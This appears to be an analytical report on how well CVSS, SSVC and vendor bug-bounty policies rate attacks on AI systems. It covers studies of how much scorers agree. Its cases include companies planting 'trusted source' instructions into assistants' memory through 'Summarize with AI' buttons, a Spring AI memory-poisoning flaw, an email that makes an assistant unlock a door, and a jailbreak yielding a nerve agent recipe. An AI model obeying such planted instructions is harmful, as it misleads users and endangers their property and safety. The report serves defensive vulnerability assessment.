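CyberExperts' *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that put hidden instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, and some of these requests include an instruction to save the company's website as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its long-term memory, it may favour the company in later answers. Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries using the technique.

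Integrity covers this attack fairly well because the company changes stored data without the user's permission. The user guide from FIRST gives a close parallel, in which a web server still runs but serves maliciously altered pages, and classifies it as a loss of integrity, not availability.

Judging how much integrity the assistant has lost is harder. Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, that could let a malicious user influence the model's later behaviour by planting text in an application's conversation memory. Lutra Security's *Prompt Injection via Memory Poisoning in PromptChatMemoryAdvisor* (2026) lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.2, based on a High loss of integrity and a Low loss of confidentiality. If the integrity loss were Low, the score would be 6.5. The published description mentions only "manipulation of model behavior",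 which could justify either integrity rating.

An attacker can also bias a single answer without changing any stored data, for example by hiding text in a product review that the assistant summarises. FIRST describes integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", which would cover a false summary and give at least a Low impact. The next sentence of the definition refers to unauthorised changes to system data, which might not cover it, and the impact would then be 0.0. FIRST already counts missing logs as a loss of integrity when they let a user deny having done something, which is some precedent for the broader reading.

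The score leaves out harm to the person who follows the advice, whichever reading is used. FIRST treats effects on users as secondary and doesn't regard users as part of a subsequent system. An organisation can use the Integrity Requirement, an Environmental metric, to record how much accurate data matters to it. The metric should be High for systems that inform health decisions, but High is already the default, so a hospital can't use it to raise the vendor's score. A restaurant guide could set it to Low, which would cut a score of 7.1 to 5.7 but leave a score of 5.3 unchanged.

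*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) also concludes that the CVSS impact metrics don't reflect degraded decisions well. It suggests adding metrics for AI, such as how easily attackers can poison a system's training data, and rescoring flaws as models change. The paper acknowledges that measuring such things consistently would be difficult, and its worked example shows why. Without giving a formula, it assigns a score of 9.0 (Critical) to an attack that infers whether a particular record was in a model's training data, while Microsoft rates that type of attack Moderate at most.

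A model can also give biased advice without an attacker, for example by serving some groups worse than others. CVSS can't score that, because there is nothing to exploit.

### A harmful physical action

Google's AI bug bounty programme covers "rogue actions", and SQ Magazine gives unlocking smart-home devices as an example. If an assistant automatically reads incoming email and controls the front door, a malicious email could make it unlock the door.

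The lock is a subsequent system, and its loss of integrity is High because it no longer protects the house. The assistant's loss of integrity is Low, since it carried out an unauthorised command. These values give a score of 7.7. But FIRST also says that a component serving only one system is part of that system, such as a database that only a smart speaker uses. If the lock works only through the assistant, the two form one system with a High loss of integrity, and the score rises to 8.7. Adding a keypad would make the lock a separate system again and lower the score to 7.7, even though the email would still open the door.

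The Base score doesn't include harms that follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. FIRST lists threats to life and property among the factors outside CVSS but makes an exception for injuries. An organisation that uses the product can set the Environmental metric for the subsequent system's integrity or availability to Safety, which appears in the vector string as MSI:S or MSA:S.

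The Safety value applies if the attack could predictably cause at least a "marginal" injury as defined in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems. Marginal means major injuries to one or more people, so minor injuries don't qualify. The two higher categories, one death and several deaths, get the same Safety value.

An unlocked door doesn't predictably lead to a major injury in most homes, but it might in a care home that locks its doors to keep residents with dementia away from a busy road. That care home could set MSI:S, which would raise the score from 7.7 to 8.9, or from 8.7 to 9.7 if it treats the lock and the assistant as one system.

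The CVSS Safety value is available only if the attack also affects the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, which excludes some serious harms from AI. If an assistant reveals a woman's new address to a violent former partner, the only technical loss is confidentiality, so the value doesn't apply even if violence is predictable. It also doesn't apply when a jailbroken model provides a nerve agent recipe, unless the analyst defines integrity broadly enough to include the jailbreak.

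### The six supplemental metrics

CVSS 4.0 also has six optional Supplemental metrics, which the vendor can fill in. An analyst can leave any of them as Not Defined. The last column of the table applies the metrics to the door lock in an ordinary home.

| Metric | Values | What it records | Door lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (S) | Present, Negligible | Whether the attack could predictably cause major injury or death | Negligible, because major injury is not predictable |
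| Automatable (AU) | Yes, No | Whether attackers can reliably automate attacks on many targets | Yes, because a script can email many homes |
| Recovery (R) | Automatic, User, Irrecoverable | How the system's services recover after an attack | User, because someone has to lock the door again |
| Value Density (V) | Diffuse, Concentrated | How many resources the attacker gains control of in one attack | Diffuse, because each attack opens one home |
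| Vulnerability Response Effort (RE) | Low, Moderate, High | How much work the customer's first response takes | Low, because the customer can disconnect the lock from the assistant |
| Provider Urgency (U) | Clear, Green, Amber, Red | How urgent the vendor considers the flaw, from not at all to most urgent | Amber, because the flaw is serious but easy to contain |

The vendor would add `S:N/AU:Y/R:U/V:D/RE:L/U:Amber` to the end of the vector string. The score would stay at 7.7, even if the vendor chose the most severe value for each of these metrics.

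CVSS uses the name Safety for both a Supplemental metric and a value of two Environmental metrics, so it is easy to misread. A vendor can set the Supplemental metric to `S:P` to warn customers about serious injuries, but this doesn't affect the score. Only the Environmental values, `MSI:S` and `MSA:S`, raise the score, and customers have to set those themselves. A customer who imports only the score would miss the vendor's warning. FIRST advises analysts to read the vector as well as the score, and suggests that organisations could use these metrics to handle flaws that threaten human safety through a separate process.

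Two values in the table are debatable. Recovery covers only performance and availability, and the assistant never stopped working, so Automatic would also be defensible. For the nerve agent recipe, Recovery would clearly be Automatic, even though nobody can undo the disclosure.

Automatable is the only one of CVSS v4.0's six supplemental metrics that might reflect a low success rate. FIRST intends it to mean the same as Automatable in SSVC, whose creators don't count barriers that depend on chance as obstacles to automation. CISA answered No for Automatable in the two newest records that CWE lists, without explaining why.

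Neither of those records includes any Supplemental metrics, and nobody appears to have published a method for using these metrics to record success rates or harmful content. Fazelnia and colleagues call Safety crucial and Automatable key for AI systems but don't explain how to choose their values. *Graph of Effort* (2025) addresses a different problem, proposing Automatable as a way to show how easily an attacker could use AI to exploit a flaw.

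CVSS guidance for medical devices is a possible model for AI. US regulators suggest CVSS to manufacturers as one way to rate the severity of flaws, and MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (2021) provides guidance on using it. A similar rubric for AI could make analysts interpret integrity consistently, though it couldn't add the kinds of harm that CVSS lacks.

### Rating harmful content separately

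Some companies score security flaws with CVSS or a similar scale and handle harmful content separately. Microsoft has changed its approach since its first AI classification. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) based severity on whom a manipulated response affected. If only the attacker saw the response, the issue was out of scope. Severity was higher if other users saw it or if the product used it to make decisions about them. Under those rules, the nerve agent recipe would have been out of scope, while biased advice to another user could have counted as a security vulnerability.

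Microsoft currently rates a prompt injection Critical if it can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf without user interaction, and Important if the user has to click on something.

Content-related issues are on a separate list of 11 categories, including weapons, hate speech, self-harm, fairness and misleading information. Microsoft decides whether each report is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity. It considers how detailed the response is and whether the information is available elsewhere. Content about chemical or nuclear weapons, for example, is in scope only if it includes information that the public can't readily obtain. The nerve agent recipe could therefore now be in scope, though it would still have no rating.

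Red Hat, which sells business software based on open-source code, defines Critical and Important in nearly the same way. It classifies harmful content as an AI safety issue, not a security vulnerability, if the content doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Intigriti also separates security findings from safety findings but gives both a severity. According to Barlow, it scores security findings with CVSS and safety findings with a table it designs with each customer. The table is based on the type of harm, who sees the output, how exposed the product is and what the customer fears most. In one of her examples, hateful text from a model would do far more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal company page.

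The rules seem to apply to the four attacks as follows.

| Attack | Microsoft | Red Hat | Intigriti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked orders | Critical | Critical | CVSS score |
| Nerve agent recipe | In scope if not readily available, no rating | Not a security vulnerability | Customer's table |
| Biased advice from altered memory | Probably a content issue, no rating | Unclear | Probably the customer's table |
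| Unlocked door | Critical | Critical | CVSS score |

Barlow also wants safety ratings to reflect how repeatable the harmful output is, so an unreliable jailbreak would earn a researcher less. She doesn't give a formula or a threshold.

Intigriti's method measures harm to the customer. Barlow says the table reflects what a finding would have cost the customer in real life. That works for embarrassing output, which mainly hurts the customer's brand, but it might underrate a nerve agent recipe, which could kill people who have no connection to the customer. Ratings from different customers' tables also can't be compared, so this method can't replace a public score.

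### The case for keeping content harms out of CVSS

Many security teams would say that harmful content isn't a vulnerability, so CVSS has nothing to fix. SecurityWeek reports that Google similarly excluded jailbreaks from the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025, because it didn't consider such a programme the right format for content-related issues. Google still encouraged researchers to report them.

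FIRST's definitions support this position, and stretching them produces scores from 0.0 to 8.7 for the same jailbreak. Security analysts can usually test whether data leaked, but they have no special expertise in deciding whether a joke is hateful or a chemistry answer is dangerous. Those judgements also depend on the audience, and the Environmental metrics have no field for that. If every offensive reply could get a CVE record, security teams would have to search through those records for the flaws they can patch.

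Harms outside CVSS still need severity ratings because some are much worse than others. Microsoft's content list includes both inappropriate language and help with nuclear weapons, and neither gets a rating. Microsoft may well rank them internally, but outsiders can't see how.

Some attacks, such as recommendation poisoning, cause both a security problem (the change to the assistant's memory) and a content problem (the biased advice). CVSS can score only the change to memory, so the attack scores the same whether the assistant promotes a hotel or a fake cancer treatment. Attacks of this kind need a second rating for the advice alongside the CVSS score.

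FIRST allows other groups to extend CVSS. An extension must leave the existing metrics unchanged, put any new ones in a separate group, and produce a score between 0 and 10 by adjusting the normal CVSS score. FIRST gives advice and lists extensions on its website but doesn't officially approve them. An extension for harmful content could work well for recommendation poisoning, which already has a CVSS score to adjust. The nerve agent jailbreak would start from 0.0, so its entire score would come from the new metrics.

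## Do the scores separate attacks, and do scorers agree?

A useful severity score separates more severe attacks from less severe ones and changes little when another analyst assigns it. Scores for AI flaws may not do either, since seven of OWASP's ten AIVSS examples ended up Critical and EchoLeak's two CVSS scores are 1.8 points apart.

### Fifty-six attacks under four systems

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, an early test from December 2024, two researchers scored 56 published attacks, eight of each of seven types. They used CVSS 3.1, SSVC and two older methods, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. Microsoft's DREAD averages ratings out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating combines 15 ratings into a likelihood and an impact, then multiplies the two.

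GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity each scored every attack. The researchers reviewed the models' reasons, questioned apparent mistakes and averaged the three answers. All three models are much less capable than those of 2026.

They then measured how much the values varied within each type of attack. For ratings out of 10 they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose values are categories, they used entropy:

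H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of attacks with each value. H is 0 if all eight attacks have the same value. Its maximum is 1 for a metric with two values, such as Attack Complexity (AC), and 1.58 for a metric with three.

The researchers found little variation in the scores and concluded that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models. All 56 attacks scored between 5.6 and 8.0 on DREAD. SSVC's decision tree for suppliers put 47 of them in its top priority, Immediate. CVSS scores ranged from 5.3 to 9.3, with 22 attacks rated Medium, 32 High and 2 Critical.

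| Type of attack | AC High | Entropy of AC | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that uses the model's internals | 5 of 8 | 0.95 | Low | High |
| Jailbreak without access to the internals | 1 of 8 | 0.54 | Low | Mixed |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 8 | 0.95 | Low in 7, None in 1 | High |
| Evasion (small input changes that mislead the model) | 3 of 8 | 0.95 | None | High |
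| Extraction of training data or prompts | 5 of 8 | 0.95 | High | None |
| Inferring whether a record was in the training data | 2 of 8 | 0.81 | High | None |
| Poisoning of training data or reference documents | 6 of 8 | 0.81 | Low | High |

Availability is None for all 56 attacks, so its entropy is 0. Confidentiality and integrity each have an entropy of 0 in six of the seven types. AC splits the whole set almost evenly, with 27 attacks rated High and 29 rated Low. The researchers also consider AC the most informative CVSS metric, but they want more levels, such as Minimal, Medium and Very High. They suggest adding success rates too, but acknowledge that these are hard to measure.

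### What the low variation means

Similar scores count against a scoring system only if the attacks differ in severity and the scorers could tell. Some of the similarity arises because the study grouped most attacks by what they achieve, which nearly fixes the impact metrics in advance. For example, eight ways of extracting training data all cause a loss of confidentiality. Across all 56 attacks, however, the entropy of confidentiality is 1.41, close to the maximum. The impact metrics therefore separate stealing data from manipulating a model's output, but not one method of stealing data from another.

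The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary flaws, whose vectors cluster too. According to *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021), 65 of the 2,496 possible CVSS 3.1 vectors covered 90% of published CVEs. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 31,000 CVE records, which allows a comparison metric by metric. The next table shows how often each metric takes its most common value, so a lower percentage means more variation.

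| CVSS 3.1 metric | 56 AI attacks | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 98% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 52% | 84% |
| Privileges Required | 86% | 50% |
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Scope | 61% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 55% | 45% |
| Integrity | 63% | 37% |
| Availability | 100% | 40% |

Scores for the AI attacks vary less than scores for ordinary flaws on six of the eight metrics, which supports the researchers' general complaint. Some of this uniformity is accurate, since attackers reach most language models over a network. But scores vary much more for the AI attacks on AC, which is arguably the CVSS 3.1 metric best suited to recording that an attack is unreliable.

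The individual scores in the study's appendix suggest that the AC values aren't trustworthy, so their variation is weak evidence that CVSS separates the attacks. The three models agreed on AC for only 23 of the 56 attacks. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement is worse for the overall scores. The highest and lowest of the three scores for the same attack are 2.2 points apart on average. The intraclass correlation measures how much scores depend on the attack rather than the scorer. Even after allowing for some models being stricter than others, it is about 0.04 out of 1, so one model's score for an attack barely helps predict another's.

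The models also reused the same scores across many attacks. Perplexity used only four vectors for all 56 attacks. It had one pattern for extraction and inference and another for everything else, and only AC varied within each. For all eight jailbreaks that don't need the target model's internals, Llama rated the loss of confidentiality High and the loss of integrity Low, while Perplexity rated them None and High.

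Averaging then hid these disagreements. All 16 jailbreaks ended up with a Low loss of confidentiality, although the models had chosen either High or None for each of them. The entropy of 0 for these attacks therefore comes from the averaging and doesn't show that the models agreed. The averaging was also inconsistent. For two of the prompt injections, each of the three models gave both the same vector, but their final scores are 7.5 and 8.2.

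Human review may have added variation elsewhere. When GPT-4o gave two attacks the same OWASP ratings, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed a few numbers. The coefficient of variation is a poor guide for ratings near zero. All eight availability ratings for evasion attacks are 0 or 1 out of 10, yet the study lists a coefficient of 83%. The correct figure is 58%. The study's highest figure for DREAD, 21% for the reproducibility of prompt injections, should be 15%.

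The researchers checked their method on nine older CVEs with published assessments. The models matched the full CVSS vector for seven, but all the SSVC values for only one. These CVEs date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have reproduced the CVSS vectors from their training data. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that including the CVE number in a prompt greatly improved the results because models retrieved the known vector instead of working it out. The models could not have done this for the 56 attacks, which had no published scores.

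CVSS may well be too coarse to separate AI attacks, but the study can't show that, because scorers who disagree this much would obscure the differences between attacks under any system.

### How far people agree on ordinary flaws

People disagree about how to score flaws in ordinary software too. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS. Participants scored common flaws with CVSS 3.1 and were inconsistent on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, even for cross-site scripting, a very common flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Most participants still considered CVSS useful.

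Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. That sounds worse than it may be, because the survey gave each person four flaws. If the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one of four ratings, and the changes were independent, only about a quarter of the individual ratings changed:

1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68

Wunder and colleagues found that scoring mistakes had more to do with the CVSS metrics than with the scorer's work experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of participants had never read.

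They summarise two earlier studies that also found disagreement in scoring. Holm and Afridi (2015) had 384 people score flaws with CVSS 2, and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from NVD's. Allodi and colleagues (2020) tested 73 people on CVSS 3.0. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but the scores of those two groups also varied widely. Allodi and colleagues left out Scope because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about it. Scope accounts for most of the difference between EchoLeak's two scores.

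Scorers could easily agree less on AI flaws than they did in the study by Wunder and colleagues, which concentrated on metrics that depend little on context. In a preliminary survey, experts had struggled to judge Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and the impact metrics without knowing more about the affected system. Attack Complexity and the impact metrics also cause the most trouble with AI attacks. Participants in the main survey also scored minor weaknesses inconsistently, such as a server revealing its software version. Some questioned whether CVSS suited these weaknesses at all, a doubt that also applies to jailbreaks.

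### NVD and a company that studies AI software

HiddenLayer is a security company that looks for flaws in AI software and other products. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer* (2025) compares the metric values that NVD and HiddenLayer assigned to 32 flaws. They agree on 237 of 256 values, or 92.6%.

This figure overstates the agreement. Only 21 of the 32 vectors match completely, and those 21 include just five different vectors, because HiddenLayer reported similar flaws in batches. One vector appears ten times and another seven times, so the comparison counts some judgements repeatedly. Where the two scorers disagree, a few metrics can change the score greatly. The scores below are calculated from the published vectors.

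| Flaw | HiddenLayer | NVD | Metrics that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-27319 | 4.4 (Medium) | 9.1 (Critical) | 4 of 8 |
| CVE-2024-24594 | 9.9 (Critical) | 5.4 (Medium) | 4 of 8 |
| CVE-2024-45856 | 9.0 (Critical) | 5.4 (Medium) | 3 of 8 |

Scorers disagree mostly about how much damage the attack does. For CVE-2024-27319, NVD set the Attack Vector to Network because its analyst lacked information, and set confidentiality and availability to High because the record listed no limiting factors. For the other two CVEs, it rated the impact lower because the damage did not appear critical.

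HiddenLayer and NVD agree on AC for all 32 flaws, including three rated High. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that scorers would agree on nondeterministic attacks, because most of the flaws are conventional coding mistakes that behave the same way every time. Scorers will also often agree by chance when most flaws are Low. If two scorers each rated a random 16% of flaws High and the rest Low, they would still agree 73% of the time.

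### Language models as scorers of ordinary flaws

The same imbalance makes AC hard to predict. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six language models the text descriptions from their 31,000 CVE records, without the CVE numbers, and compared the models' answers with the CVSS values in the records. GPT-5 did best on AC, with 84.66% correct. Always answering Low would have been correct 83.85% of the time, more often than the other five models were.

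The models were much better at other metrics.

| Metric | Best model | Always choosing the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Attack Vector | 89.4% | 72.7% |
| User Interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |

Combining the six models' answers raised accuracy on AC by only 0.24 percentage points, and by 3.1 points at most on any metric. The models often made the same mistakes. For example, all six were wrong about availability on 28.7% of records. Averaging several models, as in the study of 56 attacks, therefore can't be relied on to remove their errors.

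The researchers blame the CVE descriptions, which often omit details such as the privileges an attacker needs. When asked about a sample of its errors, GPT-4o cited ambiguous wording as the reason for assuming Low complexity and no privileges. A model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. Longer descriptions didn't improve accuracy, so accuracy probably depends on whether the descriptions include the right facts.

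The CVSS values in the records aren't a perfect standard either. For example, NVD changed most of IBM's High AC values to Low, so a model could be marked wrong for choosing the value NVD would have chosen.

Newer models may interpret the descriptions better, but they can't recover facts the descriptions omit, such as an attack's success rate. A model that assigned Low complexity every time would be consistent, but its scores wouldn't show how reliably each attack works.

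### What would settle the question

The most useful test would have several analysts independently score the same AI flaws under each system, using identical evidence, including success rates, test conditions and the tools available to the model. The sample should include minor flaws as well as famous ones, and some ordinary software flaws for comparison. CJS would need its own set of hacking jailbreaks.

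The researchers could then compare how much scores vary between flaws with how much they vary between analysts. Reporting agreement on each metric separately would show whether analysts disagree about reliability, impact or the boundary between systems. The researchers should also repeat the test after a few months, since the same analyst may change their mind.

Analysts who rated every flaw Critical would agree perfectly, so the researchers would also have to follow the flaws and see whether higher scores went with more exploitation or greater harm. Which outcome they should measure depends on the scoring system. CVSS Base scores leave out the likelihood of attack, so they can be fairly compared only with the damage done by each successful attack. SSVC is meant to set priorities, so the researchers should check whether the flaws it marked as urgent were the ones that hurt organisations that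 waited.

Hosted AI services would complicate this follow-up. A vendor that fixes a severe flaw for everyone before disclosing the flaw may prevent all harm, which would make a high score look wrong. Researchers would need to focus on flaws that stayed open long enough for attackers to use them, or estimate the damage by reproducing the attacks in realistic test systems.
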